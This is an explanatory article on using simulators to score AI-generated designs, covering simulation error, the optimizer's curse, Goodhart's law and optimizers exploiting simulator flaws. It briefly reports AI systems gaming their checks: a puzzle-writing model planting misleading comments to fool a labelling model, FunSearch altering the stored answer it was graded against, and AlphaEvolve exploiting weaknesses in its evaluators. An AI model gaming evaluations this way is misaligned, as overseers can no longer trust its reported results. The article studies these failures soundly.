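# Simulators as Judges of AI-Designed Artifacts, and How Optimizers Exploit Simulation Error

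## What does a simulator do when it judges a design?

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a design would behave if somebody built it. Engineers have long used simulators to test wings, bridges and circuits before paying for a prototype. AI systems now propose many such designs, along with molecules, materials and robot controllers, and some are so strange that no expert can assess them by eye, so a simulator judges them instead. It gives each design a score, and a search program keeps the designs that score well. An optimizer is any such search program, from an evolutionary algorithm to a language model that revises its own proposals.

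Every simulator gets some things wrong. The difference between a design's score and its true performance is the simulation error, and a search through thousands of designs tends to select one whose error makes its score too high. This can happen by chance (the optimizer's curse) or because the high score depends on a flaw in the simulator (exploitation). How much this matters varies widely by field, and in some fields simulated scores have predicted physical results very well.

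### The design loop

Model rocketry gives a small example. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, asked language models to design a rocket that climbs to 3,048 metres (10,000 feet) and no higher. The model picks a motor from a list, sets the dimensions and materials of the body, nose and fins, chooses parachutes, and returns all of this as a block of settings. RocketPy, a program that calculates rocket trajectories, works out the flight. A formula then turns the flight into a score:

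score = 0.5 × altitude + 0.15 × cost + 0.15 × landing speed + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × drift

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a rocket peaks 20% short of the target altitude, which scores 0.8. It holds together, which scores 1. It costs $600, which scores 0.4 because the cost score falls to 0 at $1,000. It lands at 5 metres per second, which scores 0.8 because that score falls to 0 at 25, and 300 metres from the pad, which scores 0.67 because that score falls to 0 at 914. The weighted sum is about 0.75. The optimizer then proposes another rocket, RocketPy simulates its flight, and the rocket with the higher score counts as the better design.

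Simonds ran this loop in two ways. In one, the models received their earlier attempts and the results, then tried again. Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.73 out of 100 over thirty rounds. A person with years of experience in student rocketry competitions scored slightly higher, reaching 76.57 in at most ten attempts. In the other, Simonds used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its high-scoring outputs become more likely. A small model trained this way reached 79.98 after roughly 3,000 simulated flights. On a harder task, landing close to a chosen point, it scored 95.6 and the human scored 91.6.

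Simonds reports only simulated flights, so the experiment shows that the trained model beats one experienced competitor at scoring well in RocketPy. Whether it designs better real rockets depends on how closely RocketPy's simulations match real flights. Simonds cites errors below 2% in peak altitude across several documented test flights, which is encouraging for ordinary rockets, but concedes that the program cannot capture every complication of manufacture or weather. Simonds also had to add some rules by hand, such as requiring the body to be wider than the motor inside it, because impossible rockets made the simulation fail.

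Heavier engineering uses the same loop. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026) applies it to particle detectors and keeps a new design only if its simulated reward is higher than the best so far. *RocketAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent for designing the thrust chambers of liquid-fuel rockets.

### Three kinds of simulator

RocketPy solves the equations of motion to calculate a rocket's flight moment by moment. Finite-element programs also solve physical equations, dividing a structure into many small pieces and calculating the forces between them.

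Empirical scoring functions add up a few features of a design, using weights fitted to past measurements. They leave out most of the physics. Drug researchers use them to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, from features such as the number and type of contacts between the two.

In models learned from data, training determines even which features the model uses. A neural network is trained on many designs and their measured or simulated performance, and learns the relation between the two. Engineers call a fast model like this a surrogate when it replaces a slower simulator or experiments. A surrogate can evaluate a design in a fraction of the time, but it reproduces the errors in its training data and adds some of its own.

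The boundaries between the three kinds are loose. Even a textbook equation for a ball in flight needs a measured drag coefficient. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) finds much the same types of error in learned models as in conventional ones, so one account of where errors come from can cover all three kinds.

### Where simulation error comes from

A thrown ball can illustrate most of what a simulator does when it judges a design. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses this example in *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), where VVUQ stands for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. A launcher throws a 200-gram ball at 50 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. The simulator predicts an average range of 86.61 metres, but the ten launches in the example average 80.26 metres.

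Missing or wrong physics is one possible reason. The equations include only gravity and air drag, so a headwind or a spinning ball would make their prediction wrong. ASME attributes the whole 6.35-metre gap to this source, but the uncertainties in the prediction and the measurements combine to about 6.8 metres, so the gap could have arisen without any missing physics. *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (National Research Council, 2012) gives a clearer example, in which an aluminium rod strikes an aluminium plate. The analyst treats the metal as a fluid and ignores its strength, which is reasonable only if the impact is fast enough. The underlying conservation laws are close to certain, but this assumption holds over a much narrower range of conditions, which limits how reliable the prediction can be.

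Input values can also be wrong. In the ball example, the drag coefficient is uncertain by about 10% and the air density by 5%, and the launcher's speed and angle vary by 1% each. ASME ran the simulator 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges, and the predicted distance had a standard deviation of 5.89 metres. The drag coefficient contributed most to this variation.

Numerical approximation is necessary because a computer cannot calculate motion continuously. The ASME program moves the ball forward in steps of a twentieth of a second, treating its velocity and the forces on it as constant within each step. ASME estimates the resulting error at about 2.78 metres by repeating the calculation with different step sizes and extrapolating to a step of zero.

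The same kind of error can destroy a large structure. On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sprang a leak and sank in a fjord. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million. According to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the finite-element model had under-predicted the shear forces near the failure by about 45%. An account from the University of Notre Dame describes the finite-element code as well known and already proven on this type of structure, and only a later analysis with a different algorithm revealed the poor approximation in one critical area. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) names a second cause, badly detailed steel reinforcement in the concrete.

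The last source of error is programming bugs. A wrong sign in front of the drag term would make the simulated ball speed up as it flew, but most bugs are not that easy to spot. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) quotes an analysis of scientific software that counted about 8 serious faults per thousand lines of code in C and about 12 in Fortran. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain around a thousand. The National Research Council calls bugs "the rule, not the exception" in complex codes. It also found that analysts mostly study the effect of uncertain inputs and give the other sources of error substantially less attention.

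### Verification, validation and fidelity

Engineers check simulators through verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with experiments to test whether the equations describe reality well enough for a stated use. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) splits verification into testing the code on problems with known answers and estimating the numerical error in the calculation at hand. For the ball, perfect verification would remove the bugs and the 2.78-metre error, but not the errors from the wind or the drag coefficient.

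NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines validation relative to a model's intended uses, so validating a simulator for one use does not validate it for every other use. A simulator's validated domain is the range of designs and conditions over which it has been compared with reference data. Those data can come from a physical test, but NASA also accepts a better simulator as the reference. The term "reference evaluation" covers both.

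Calibration adjusts the uncertain numbers in a simulator until its output matches observations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against confusing it with validation. Someone who tunes the drag coefficient until the simulated ball lands at 80.26 metres has already used those ten launches for calibration, and needs new ones to test whether the tuned simulator predicts anything.

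Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the physical quantity it represents. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a design's performance in simulation and its performance once built.

### Judging what experts cannot judge

Despite these errors, simulators are useful as judges, partly because simulating a design is cheaper than building it. Nobody would build 3,000 rockets to train one small model. Simulators are also unaffected by how a design is presented, whereas human reviewers and language models respond to presentation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects stories from AI researchers, describes a pair of language models, one that wrote programming puzzles and another that labelled the skills each puzzle required. The writer began opening simple scripts with comments claiming that they involved sophisticated skills, and the labeller repeated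 those claims. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments. RocketPy calculates a trajectory from inputs such as a fin's span, so a written argument for the fin can't affect the result.

A simulator can also judge a design that nobody understands. The best-known case comes from quantum optics, where physicists arrange crystals, mirrors and beam splitters to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties match in ways that classical physics cannot explain. The dimension of the entanglement is roughly the number of matching alternatives. Mario Krenn, a physicist who was then a doctoral student in Vienna, uses colours to explain three-dimensional entanglement, in which both photons are red, both are green, or both are blue.

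Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* reports that in late 2013 Krenn and colleagues spent weeks at the blackboard trying, without success, to find a way to entangle three photons in three dimensions. Krenn then wrote a simulator that calculates the quantum state produced by an arrangement of optical parts, and added a program to search through arrangements. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the result, Melvin, which places parts at random in six light paths, with about 10^15 possible arrangements, and tests whether the calculated state has the wanted entanglement. A further version of the search saves useful arrangements to use as new parts. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, Melvin found 51 experiments, including one for the state the group had failed to reach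 by hand. Krenn told APS Physics, in *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments*, that it was still hard to see intuitively what was going on in them.

One result looked wrong. Krenn had given the program two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed that the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program reported 10. Scientific American quotes Krenn's first thought: "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist." That was a sensible guess, given how many faults scientific software contains, but it was mistaken. After days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's doctoral adviser, Krenn realised that the program had used a technique new to Krenn, which Leonard Mandel's group had devised in the early 1990s. If the photons' paths overlap so exactly that no measurement could reveal which crystal emitted them, the crystal of origin becomes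 one more alternative available for entanglement.

In *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016), Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues turned this into a general method and credited the computer's output for the idea. In its simplest form, two crystals stand in a row and each emits the same pair of untwisted photons, written |0,0⟩. A device behind the first crystal gives each of its photons one unit of twist, which makes that pair |1,1⟩. Neither crystal produces entanglement on its own, but because nothing shows which crystal emitted the pair, the light leaves in the entangled state (|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√2.

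Laboratory experiments have since confirmed the principle. In *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019) built a version with three crystals and measured how well the light matched the calculated states. The three-dimensional states scored between 85 and 90%, where 100% is a perfect match. They attributed the shortfall mainly to small misalignments and imperfect optics. Melvin's idealised rules for optical parts leave out such flaws, so the shortfall is a fairly modest sim-to-real gap. Lan-Tian Feng's group extended the idea to four photons on a silicon chip in *On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state* (2021). A later program, PyTheus, generated a scheme for entangling photons that had never interacted. Arlt and Krenn (2025) note in *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with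 photons that never interacted* that an experiment demonstrated it in 2024.

These experiments test the principle behind the ten-dimensional arrangement, but not the arrangement itself. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because physicists know the rules for these optical parts very well and Melvin applied them with exact symbolic algebra, which leaves no rounding error. Imperfect parts and bugs were about the only things that could go wrong. Simulators of wings or proteins don't have these advantages.

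### Prediction and proof

Even Melvin's results had to be tested in a laboratory. Simulators differ in this respect from proof checkers, which are programs that test every step of a formal mathematical proof against the rules of logic. If the checker works and the theorem is stated as intended, a proof that passes needs no further test. Some design problems can be checked just as conclusively. For example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch looked for large sets of grid points with no three on a line, and a computer can test every triple. The software around such a check can still have flaws. One of the FunSearch researchers told Dharna and colleagues that the system had at times altered the stored answer against which its output was compared.

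A simulator can have holes like that too, and it also has a limit that fixing the software can't remove. A flawless run shows only that the ball lands about 87 metres away if the equations and inputs describe the world correctly. Ten launches showed that the distance was nearer 80, but there is no launch data for a design that nobody has built.

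## Why does the design with the best simulated score tend to disappoint?

A simulator can be right on average and still overrate the design it ranks first. A design can reach the top because it is good, because simulation error happened to raise its score, or both. In a large search, chance error has nearly always raised the winner's score somewhat, so the winner tends to do worse in a physical test than its score predicted, even if the simulator has no bugs.

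Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They had business decisions in mind, such as how to develop an oil field, but their argument applies to anything people choose by score.

### Three equal designs

Suppose three designs each have a true value of 0. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, even though that design's true value is still 0.

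The gap between the winner's score and its true value is the disappointment. It grows with the number of designs, N, because more designs bring more chances of an unusually large error. A single normal error exceeds 3 standard deviations about once in 740 tries. In a search of a thousand designs, the chance that at least one error does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or about 74%. Smith and Winkler give average disappointments for up to ten designs, and the same calculation extends to larger searches:

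| Number of equally good designs | Average disappointment (in standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The growth is slow. A search a thousand times larger, a million designs instead of a thousand, makes the disappointment only 50% worse.

The top-scoring design can disappoint on average even when the designs differ in true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative if the scores are unbiased. Let W be the top-scoring design and B the truly best one. W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's. So W's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is at least as high as B's. Which design is B doesn't depend on the errors, so B's error averages zero, and W's must average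 zero or more.

Equal designs are the worst case, because error alone decides which one scores highest. Smith and Winkler also tried three designs with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. With a gap Δ of 1, the best design gets the top score 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. These figures become 92% and 0.21 with a gap of 2, and 98% and 0.07 with a gap of 3. The 2006 paper understated the disappointments, giving 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives the right values.

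### How much of a high score is real

In most searches, the designs differ in real performance and the simulator's errors are substantial. Suppose an optimizer generates a thousand brackets. The loads they can really carry average 100 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 10. The simulator's errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 10. The loads and errors are normally distributed and independent.

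The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The best of a thousand scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 146. True quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average bracket, and the winner actually carries about 123 kilonewtons.

The search was still worth running. A bracket picked at random carries 100 kilonewtons on average, and the winner beats a random one about 97% of the time. The strongest of the thousand carries about 132, which is about 9 more than the winner. That difference is the regret, which is separate from the disappointment of about 23. If the optimizer generates a million brackets instead, the winner's average score rises to 169 and its true strength to 134, so the bracket is better even though the disappointment has grown to 34. *The optimizer's curse*, a post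 on a statistics blog, likewise notes that the optimizer may be deciding perfectly well even though it overestimates what it has found.

A Bayesian correction can bring that estimate down. Let m be the average true value of the designs and τ its standard deviation, and let σ be the standard deviation of the errors. For a design with score s, the most probable true value v balances two pulls, one towards the average design and one towards the score:

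(m − v)/τ² + (s − v)/σ² = 0

Solving for v gives

v = m + b(s − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With normal distributions, this is also the average true value of all designs that receive the score s. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the mean. For the brackets, b is 100/200, or one half, so the winner's score of 146 shrinks to 123, which is what the winner actually carries on average. Shrinkage removes half of the winner's lead over the mean when the error is as large as the true differences, but only a tenth when the error is a third as large.

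Shrinkage works because it estimates the average true value of designs with a given score. Someone choosing a winner needs this average because they know the scores but not the true values. An unbiased simulator is instead right on average for designs with a given true value, so its highest score can still be too high on average. Choosing the design with the highest shrunken estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average.

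As Ben-Haim points out, the distributions are hard to get. Shrinkage requires the average and spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, and the scores alone don't reveal them. A spread of 14.1 among the scores could come from equal parts of quality and error, or entirely from quality. This is easier in randomized experiments, where researchers can estimate the noise in each result from the variation among their subjects. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of language models, takes each candidate's standard error as known and estimates the spread of true effects from all the candidates together. The noise exceeded this spread, so the correction removed more than half of each winner's apparent lead over the average.

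Engineers usually can't measure a simulator's error by repeating a simulation. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) rebuilt their airflow simulator on a new machine and tested a wing again. The simulator returned the same score, 33.4018, with lift and drag identical to the last digit, so the second run would have repeated any error in the first. To find σ, engineers need reference evaluations of designs like those the search produces.

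The correction also depends on the shape of the assumed distribution (the prior). A normal prior pulls a real breakthrough towards the mean as strongly as a fluke, while a prior that allows for more extreme values shrinks extreme results less. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the aim, since a method that accurately estimates how good the winner is may not be the best at identifying it.

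If every design's error has the same spread, shrinkage changes the forecasts but not the ranking. If the spreads differ, it can also change which design ranks first. Suppose one bracket scores 140 but is so unusual that its error has a standard deviation of 20, while a conventional bracket scores 130 with an error standard deviation of 5. The unusual bracket has a b of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 108. The conventional bracket has a b of 0.8, which gives an estimate of 124, so it is the better choice.

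### Errors that every design shares

The curse comes from errors that differ between designs. If the simulator adds 20 kilonewtons to every bracket's score, the same bracket still wins. The disappointment grows by 20 kilonewtons, but the regret doesn't change, and one accurate load test would reveal most of the bias.

Disappointment is smaller on average when designs share even part of their simulation error. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low, with even odds. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50% and the average disappointment is zero. Many simulation errors are partly shared. For example, a wrong value for air density affects every rocket in a search, mostly in the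 same direction, so it distorts the ranking much less than it distorts the predicted altitudes.

A constant simulator bias leaves the choice of design unchanged only if it shifts every design's score by the same amount. Simonds's rocket task rewards reaching 3,048 metres and no higher. If RocketPy overstated every altitude by 60 metres, the optimizer would choose rockets that actually peak at 2,988 metres. Even a constant bias in the score misleads anyone who compares that score with a fixed requirement, such as a minimum safe load.

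### Accuracy and selection

People often judge a surrogate by its R-squared, which compares its squared errors with the variation in the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate's R-squared can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the design it scores highest is the worst one available.

Their example has a thousand designs, half with a true value of 1 and half with a true value of 0. The surrogate predicts 999 of them perfectly and gives one of the worthless designs a score of 1.1. Its R-squared is 1 − 4 × 1.1²/1000, or 0.995, but the optimizer picks the worthless design because it has the highest score. Conversely, if two designs have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, its R-squared is −161, but the optimizer picks the better design.

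Other averages have the same weakness. For example, two surrogates might score a hundred designs, of which one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The first surrogate is off by 0.2 on every design. The second is exact except on one worthless design, which it scores at 2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, but only the first ranks the best design highest, because it scores that design at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.2. The second ranks the worthless design highest.

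An average covers all the designs, but a search uses only the top of the ranking. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's choice is within a tolerance ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never ranks two designs in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than ε. This explains why the constant bias was harmless and why the surrogate that predicted 10 instead of 1 chose correctly.

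They also put a ceiling on the over-prediction at the top. Suppose each design's error averages zero and has tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the winner's over-prediction averages at most

2σ√(ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool. It doesn't require the errors to be independent. For a thousand designs the ceiling is about 5.3σ, and for a million about 7.4σ, compared with 3.24σ and 4.86σ in the equal-designs example. The ceiling is therefore loose, but Ma and Zhao prove that the square-root-of-log growth is right, since equally good designs with normal errors reach it up to a constant factor. To double the ceiling for a thousand designs, a search would have to screen a trillion.

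The constructions show what can happen, and Ma and Zhao's experiments give some idea of how often it does. They fitted 432 surrogates to three tasks for which they already knew every true result. Two tasks involved tuning machine-learning models, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 neural-network architectures. On the tuning tasks, R-squared was a fair guide to regret, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. On the architecture task, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.38, so R-squared was a weak guide to which surrogate would choose well. Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the designs a surrogate scores highest rather than relying on R-squared.

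Some surrogates did better than their accuracy suggested. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models substantially overrated up to a third of randomly chosen candidates, but the chance of an overrated candidate winning fell to zero as the pool grew. Most of these candidates were too weak to win even with the error in their favour. A surrogate trained only on poor candidates did much worse when nobody checked its predictions. It predicted a score of 0.43 for its top-ranked candidate, whose actual score was 0.34.

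Yang and colleagues found both outcomes in wing design. Their surrogate, AeroTransformer, estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second. The reference evaluation is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves equations for the airflow and takes about 30 processor-core hours per wing. In the simplest search, an optimizer scored 4,096 wings with the surrogate and sent the 32 best to CFD. CFD returned a valid result for only 26% of them at medium lift and for none at low lift. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that worked, so it gave high scores to wings for which CFD would fail. Many of these failures were crashes in the program that divides up the space around the wing, so they don't prove that the wings were bad.

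The wings that did return a result performed very well. At medium lift, the best averaged about 33.2, slightly above what the more cautious searches found. Some of AeroTransformer's predictions were also very close. In one run, it predicted 24.85 for a wing and CFD gave 24.89. Yang and colleagues attribute its overestimates in other cases to the optimizer's curse. They say the effect is worse because the model's errors vary most far from its training data, where optimization pushes the designs.

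### Thin and heavy tails

The ceiling of 2σ√(ln N) depends on very large errors being very rare. A normal distribution has thin tails, so fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If that chance is 1/x³, for example, 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* why the tails of the error distribution matter so much for a search. If the tails are thin, enormous errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a very good design with a fairly large error, so searching harder keeps finding better designs. With heavy tails, the top score is more likely to come from an ordinary design with one enormous error.

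Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the score as a true value plus an independent error, keep only the designs that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining designs rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently thinner tail, the average falls back to that of designs picked at random, because raising the threshold selects for larger errors instead of better designs.

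If errors follow the 1/x³ distribution, the largest is typically around 10 among a thousand designs and around 100 among a million. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. In the larger search, the largest error usually exceeds the second largest by many units, so true quality has almost no influence on which design wins. Thomas and Kwa note that a little selection still helps, since the winner's true value rises at first and declines only when the search goes further.

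*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to Thomas and Kwa's post, proves that if a simulator's errors are independent of the designs' true values, designs that score above a threshold are on average no worse than designs picked at random. For an error of any given size, a design passes the threshold only if its true value is above some level, and that requirement cannot lower the average.

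Dependent errors remove that floor. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal distributions in which the true values have variance A, the errors have variance B, and the covariance between them is C. With both averages set to zero, the real share of a very high score is

(A + C)/(A + B + 2C)

When A equals B and C is zero, the formula gives the one half from the bracket example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the errors vary less than the true values, which keeps the share positive, so more search still leads to better designs. If the errors vary more and tend to favour bad designs, the share can turn negative. With A = 100, B = 400 and C = −150, it is −0.25, so every 4 extra points of score go with a design that is 1 point worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the worst designs get the largest errors and the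 average true value of the winners falls towards the lowest possible value.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post goes further and argues that a measure usually works well in the ordinary situations for which people chose it and fails in others, so its errors are nothing like random noise. I think this is true of most simulators, because their accuracy depends on how closely a design resembles those already tested. The theorems are still useful as a warning that a simulator's typical error is a poor guide to what a very large search will find.

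Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are surrogates for human ratings of text, and found that the scores mostly looked thin-tailed, including those for 16,000 passages written by a language model. Flow solvers and structural programs could behave quite differently. A simple precaution is to reject scores above a set limit. Yang and colleagues treat any ratio of lift to drag above 40 as invalid, so a wing can't win because an error gave it a ratio of 400. The best wing in their study reached 34.0.

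### Luck and exploitation

The optimizer's curse can occur without a bug in the simulator. In the bracket example, the errors were random, and two nearly identical brackets could have completely unrelated errors. The optimizer could therefore only find by chance a bracket whose error improved its score.

Errors in real simulators have causes, so similar designs often have the same errors. Suppose a structural program leaves out buckling, the sideways bowing of a slender strut under load. Each time the optimizer thins a strut, the design gets lighter with no apparent loss of strength, so its score rises. The optimizer can exploit this error by thinning the strut step by step until the real one would fold.

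Shrinkage can correct for luck if someone knows the spread of the errors. It would not fix the exploitation, because a spread measured on ordinary struts would badly understate the error on the thinnest ones, and the corrected score would still be far too high. Adding buckling to the program would end the exploitation, but the curse would remain as long as the scores contained errors that differ from one design to the next.

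The line between chance errors and simulator flaws isn't always sharp. A program that gives a design the same score every time has no truly random errors, and calling them chance only means that nobody knows in advance which designs' scores they will raise. If an optimizer screens a million random designs and one happens to trigger a rare numerical fault, the design was found by chance but owes its score to a flaw in the simulator.

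## How do optimizers exploit bugs and numerical errors in simulators?

An optimizer keeps any change that raises the score, so it can exploit a flaw in the simulator without first identifying it. Absurd designs can also win because the simulator omits a physical constraint or because the objective is badly chosen. If a high score comes from a bug or a rough approximation, solving the simulator's equations exactly would remove it. If it comes from a missing constraint, an exact solution would not change the score, but the design would fail when someone tried to build it. If the objective is badly chosen, the built design would score just as well, but nobody would want it.

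*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of stories from researchers, describes a bad objective that computer graphics researcher Karl Sims ran into in 1994. Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike crawling, but the creatures grew tall and rigid, then fell over. More accurate physics would not have helped, because a real tower also picks up speed as it falls. Sims instead gave each creature time to settle before scoring began.

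### Errors from time steps

ASME's program for the thrown ball used Euler's method, the simplest rule for advancing a simulation in small time steps. A weight on a spring shows how this rule can create energy. The spring pulls harder the further the weight is from the centre, but Euler's method uses the pull from the start of each step. On the way out that pull is too weak, and on the way back it is too strong, so the weight gains energy in both directions. If the weight swings with angular frequency ω and each step lasts h seconds, every step multiplies the energy by

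1 + h²ω²

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a simulated weight's energy grows about 4% each second if it swings once a second, and about 51-fold if it swings ten times a second.

Some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in Euler's method, which the simulator used to calculate motion. The method worked well for ordinary motion, but these creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

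Lehman and colleagues also describe a related problem that Nick Cheney and colleagues had with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and during the resulting long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program checked for contact. The program then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robot energy that its own movement hadn't produced. If the push grows in proportion to depth, like a spring's force, a cell that sinks ten times deeper gets a hundred times the energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

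In this case the simulator's accuracy depended on the design, so the search could raise scores by making the simulation less accurate. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program chose its time step.

An optimizer may exploit a simulator bug without producing unusual scores. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor describes a student's evolved soft robots, whose best score rose and then levelled off, as in a normal run. A video showed that the top-scoring robot was using a physics bug to fly away. The supervisor warns that the same thing could happen in problems that are much harder to visualize than robots.

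### Collisions and contact

Programs that simulate solid objects must detect when two of them touch and calculate what happens next. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the code that does this. When the corners of two body parts on the same creature met in a certain way, the program threw the creature into the air. During the development of NERO, a 2005 video game with evolving robots, a bug in the game engine let the robots wiggle straight up walls.

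OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is better known, although the agents' most famous trick has little to do with contact errors. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders got a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Both teams could grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place.

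After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. The seekers later used ramps to climb in, so the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers began taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

This "box surfing" works because an agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is on the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. A person standing on a real box can't move it this way, because they would need to push against something outside the box. MuJoCo calculated the motion correctly from the forces, but nobody had coded a rule that an agent must be on the ground to move itself.

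Packt Hub lists further examples from OpenAI's experiment. These include hiders that abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The objective was also flawed. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. OpenAI describes such exploits as quite common when people build environments of this kind.

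### Meshes that make weak structures look stiff

A search can also exploit numerical errors in a program that has no bugs. In topology optimization, a standard engineering method, a program searches for the way to arrange a fixed amount of material within a region so that it bends least under a given load. The program divides the region into small elements and makes each one solid or empty. With simple four-cornered elements, the best-scoring layout often contains patches of alternating solid and empty squares, like a chessboard.

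The solid squares in a checkerboard patch touch only at their corners. A real joint with no width would carry almost no load. But in the program, elements connect through their corner points, so two squares that share a corner pass force through it as if the joint were sound. Each element can also deform in only a few simple ways, which makes it stiffer than real material. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) showed in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* that these elements make a checkerboard look artificially stiff. The search therefore uses its limited material to gain stiffness that a real part wouldn't have. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, a page in a commercial software manual, warns users that such a layout is not a valid design.

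*HoneyTop90* (2022) applies the same method to the same beam with two meshes, one of four-sided elements and the other of hexagons. The four-sided elements produce checkerboards but the hexagons don't, because any two hexagons that touch share a whole edge. Doubling the number of elements in each direction doesn't remove the checkerboards, since the squares of material shrink with the elements.

*Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) lists several repairs for checkerboards: filters that average each element with its neighbours, elements that can deform in more ways, and a mesh that is finer for the forces than for the material. The finer mesh puts several elements in each solid square, so the program can calculate how weak the square's corners are. Some of these methods are also supported by a proof, which few other repairs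 for exploits have. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) proves that suitable restrictions on the layout stop checkerboards from persisting as the mesh gets finer.

### Overflow, sampling and rounding

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The solutions created forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave perfect scores to landings that would have been disastrous.

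Searches in pure mathematics can run into similar errors, even though they don't simulate a physical world. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and an evaluator to score their output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited weaknesses in the evaluators.

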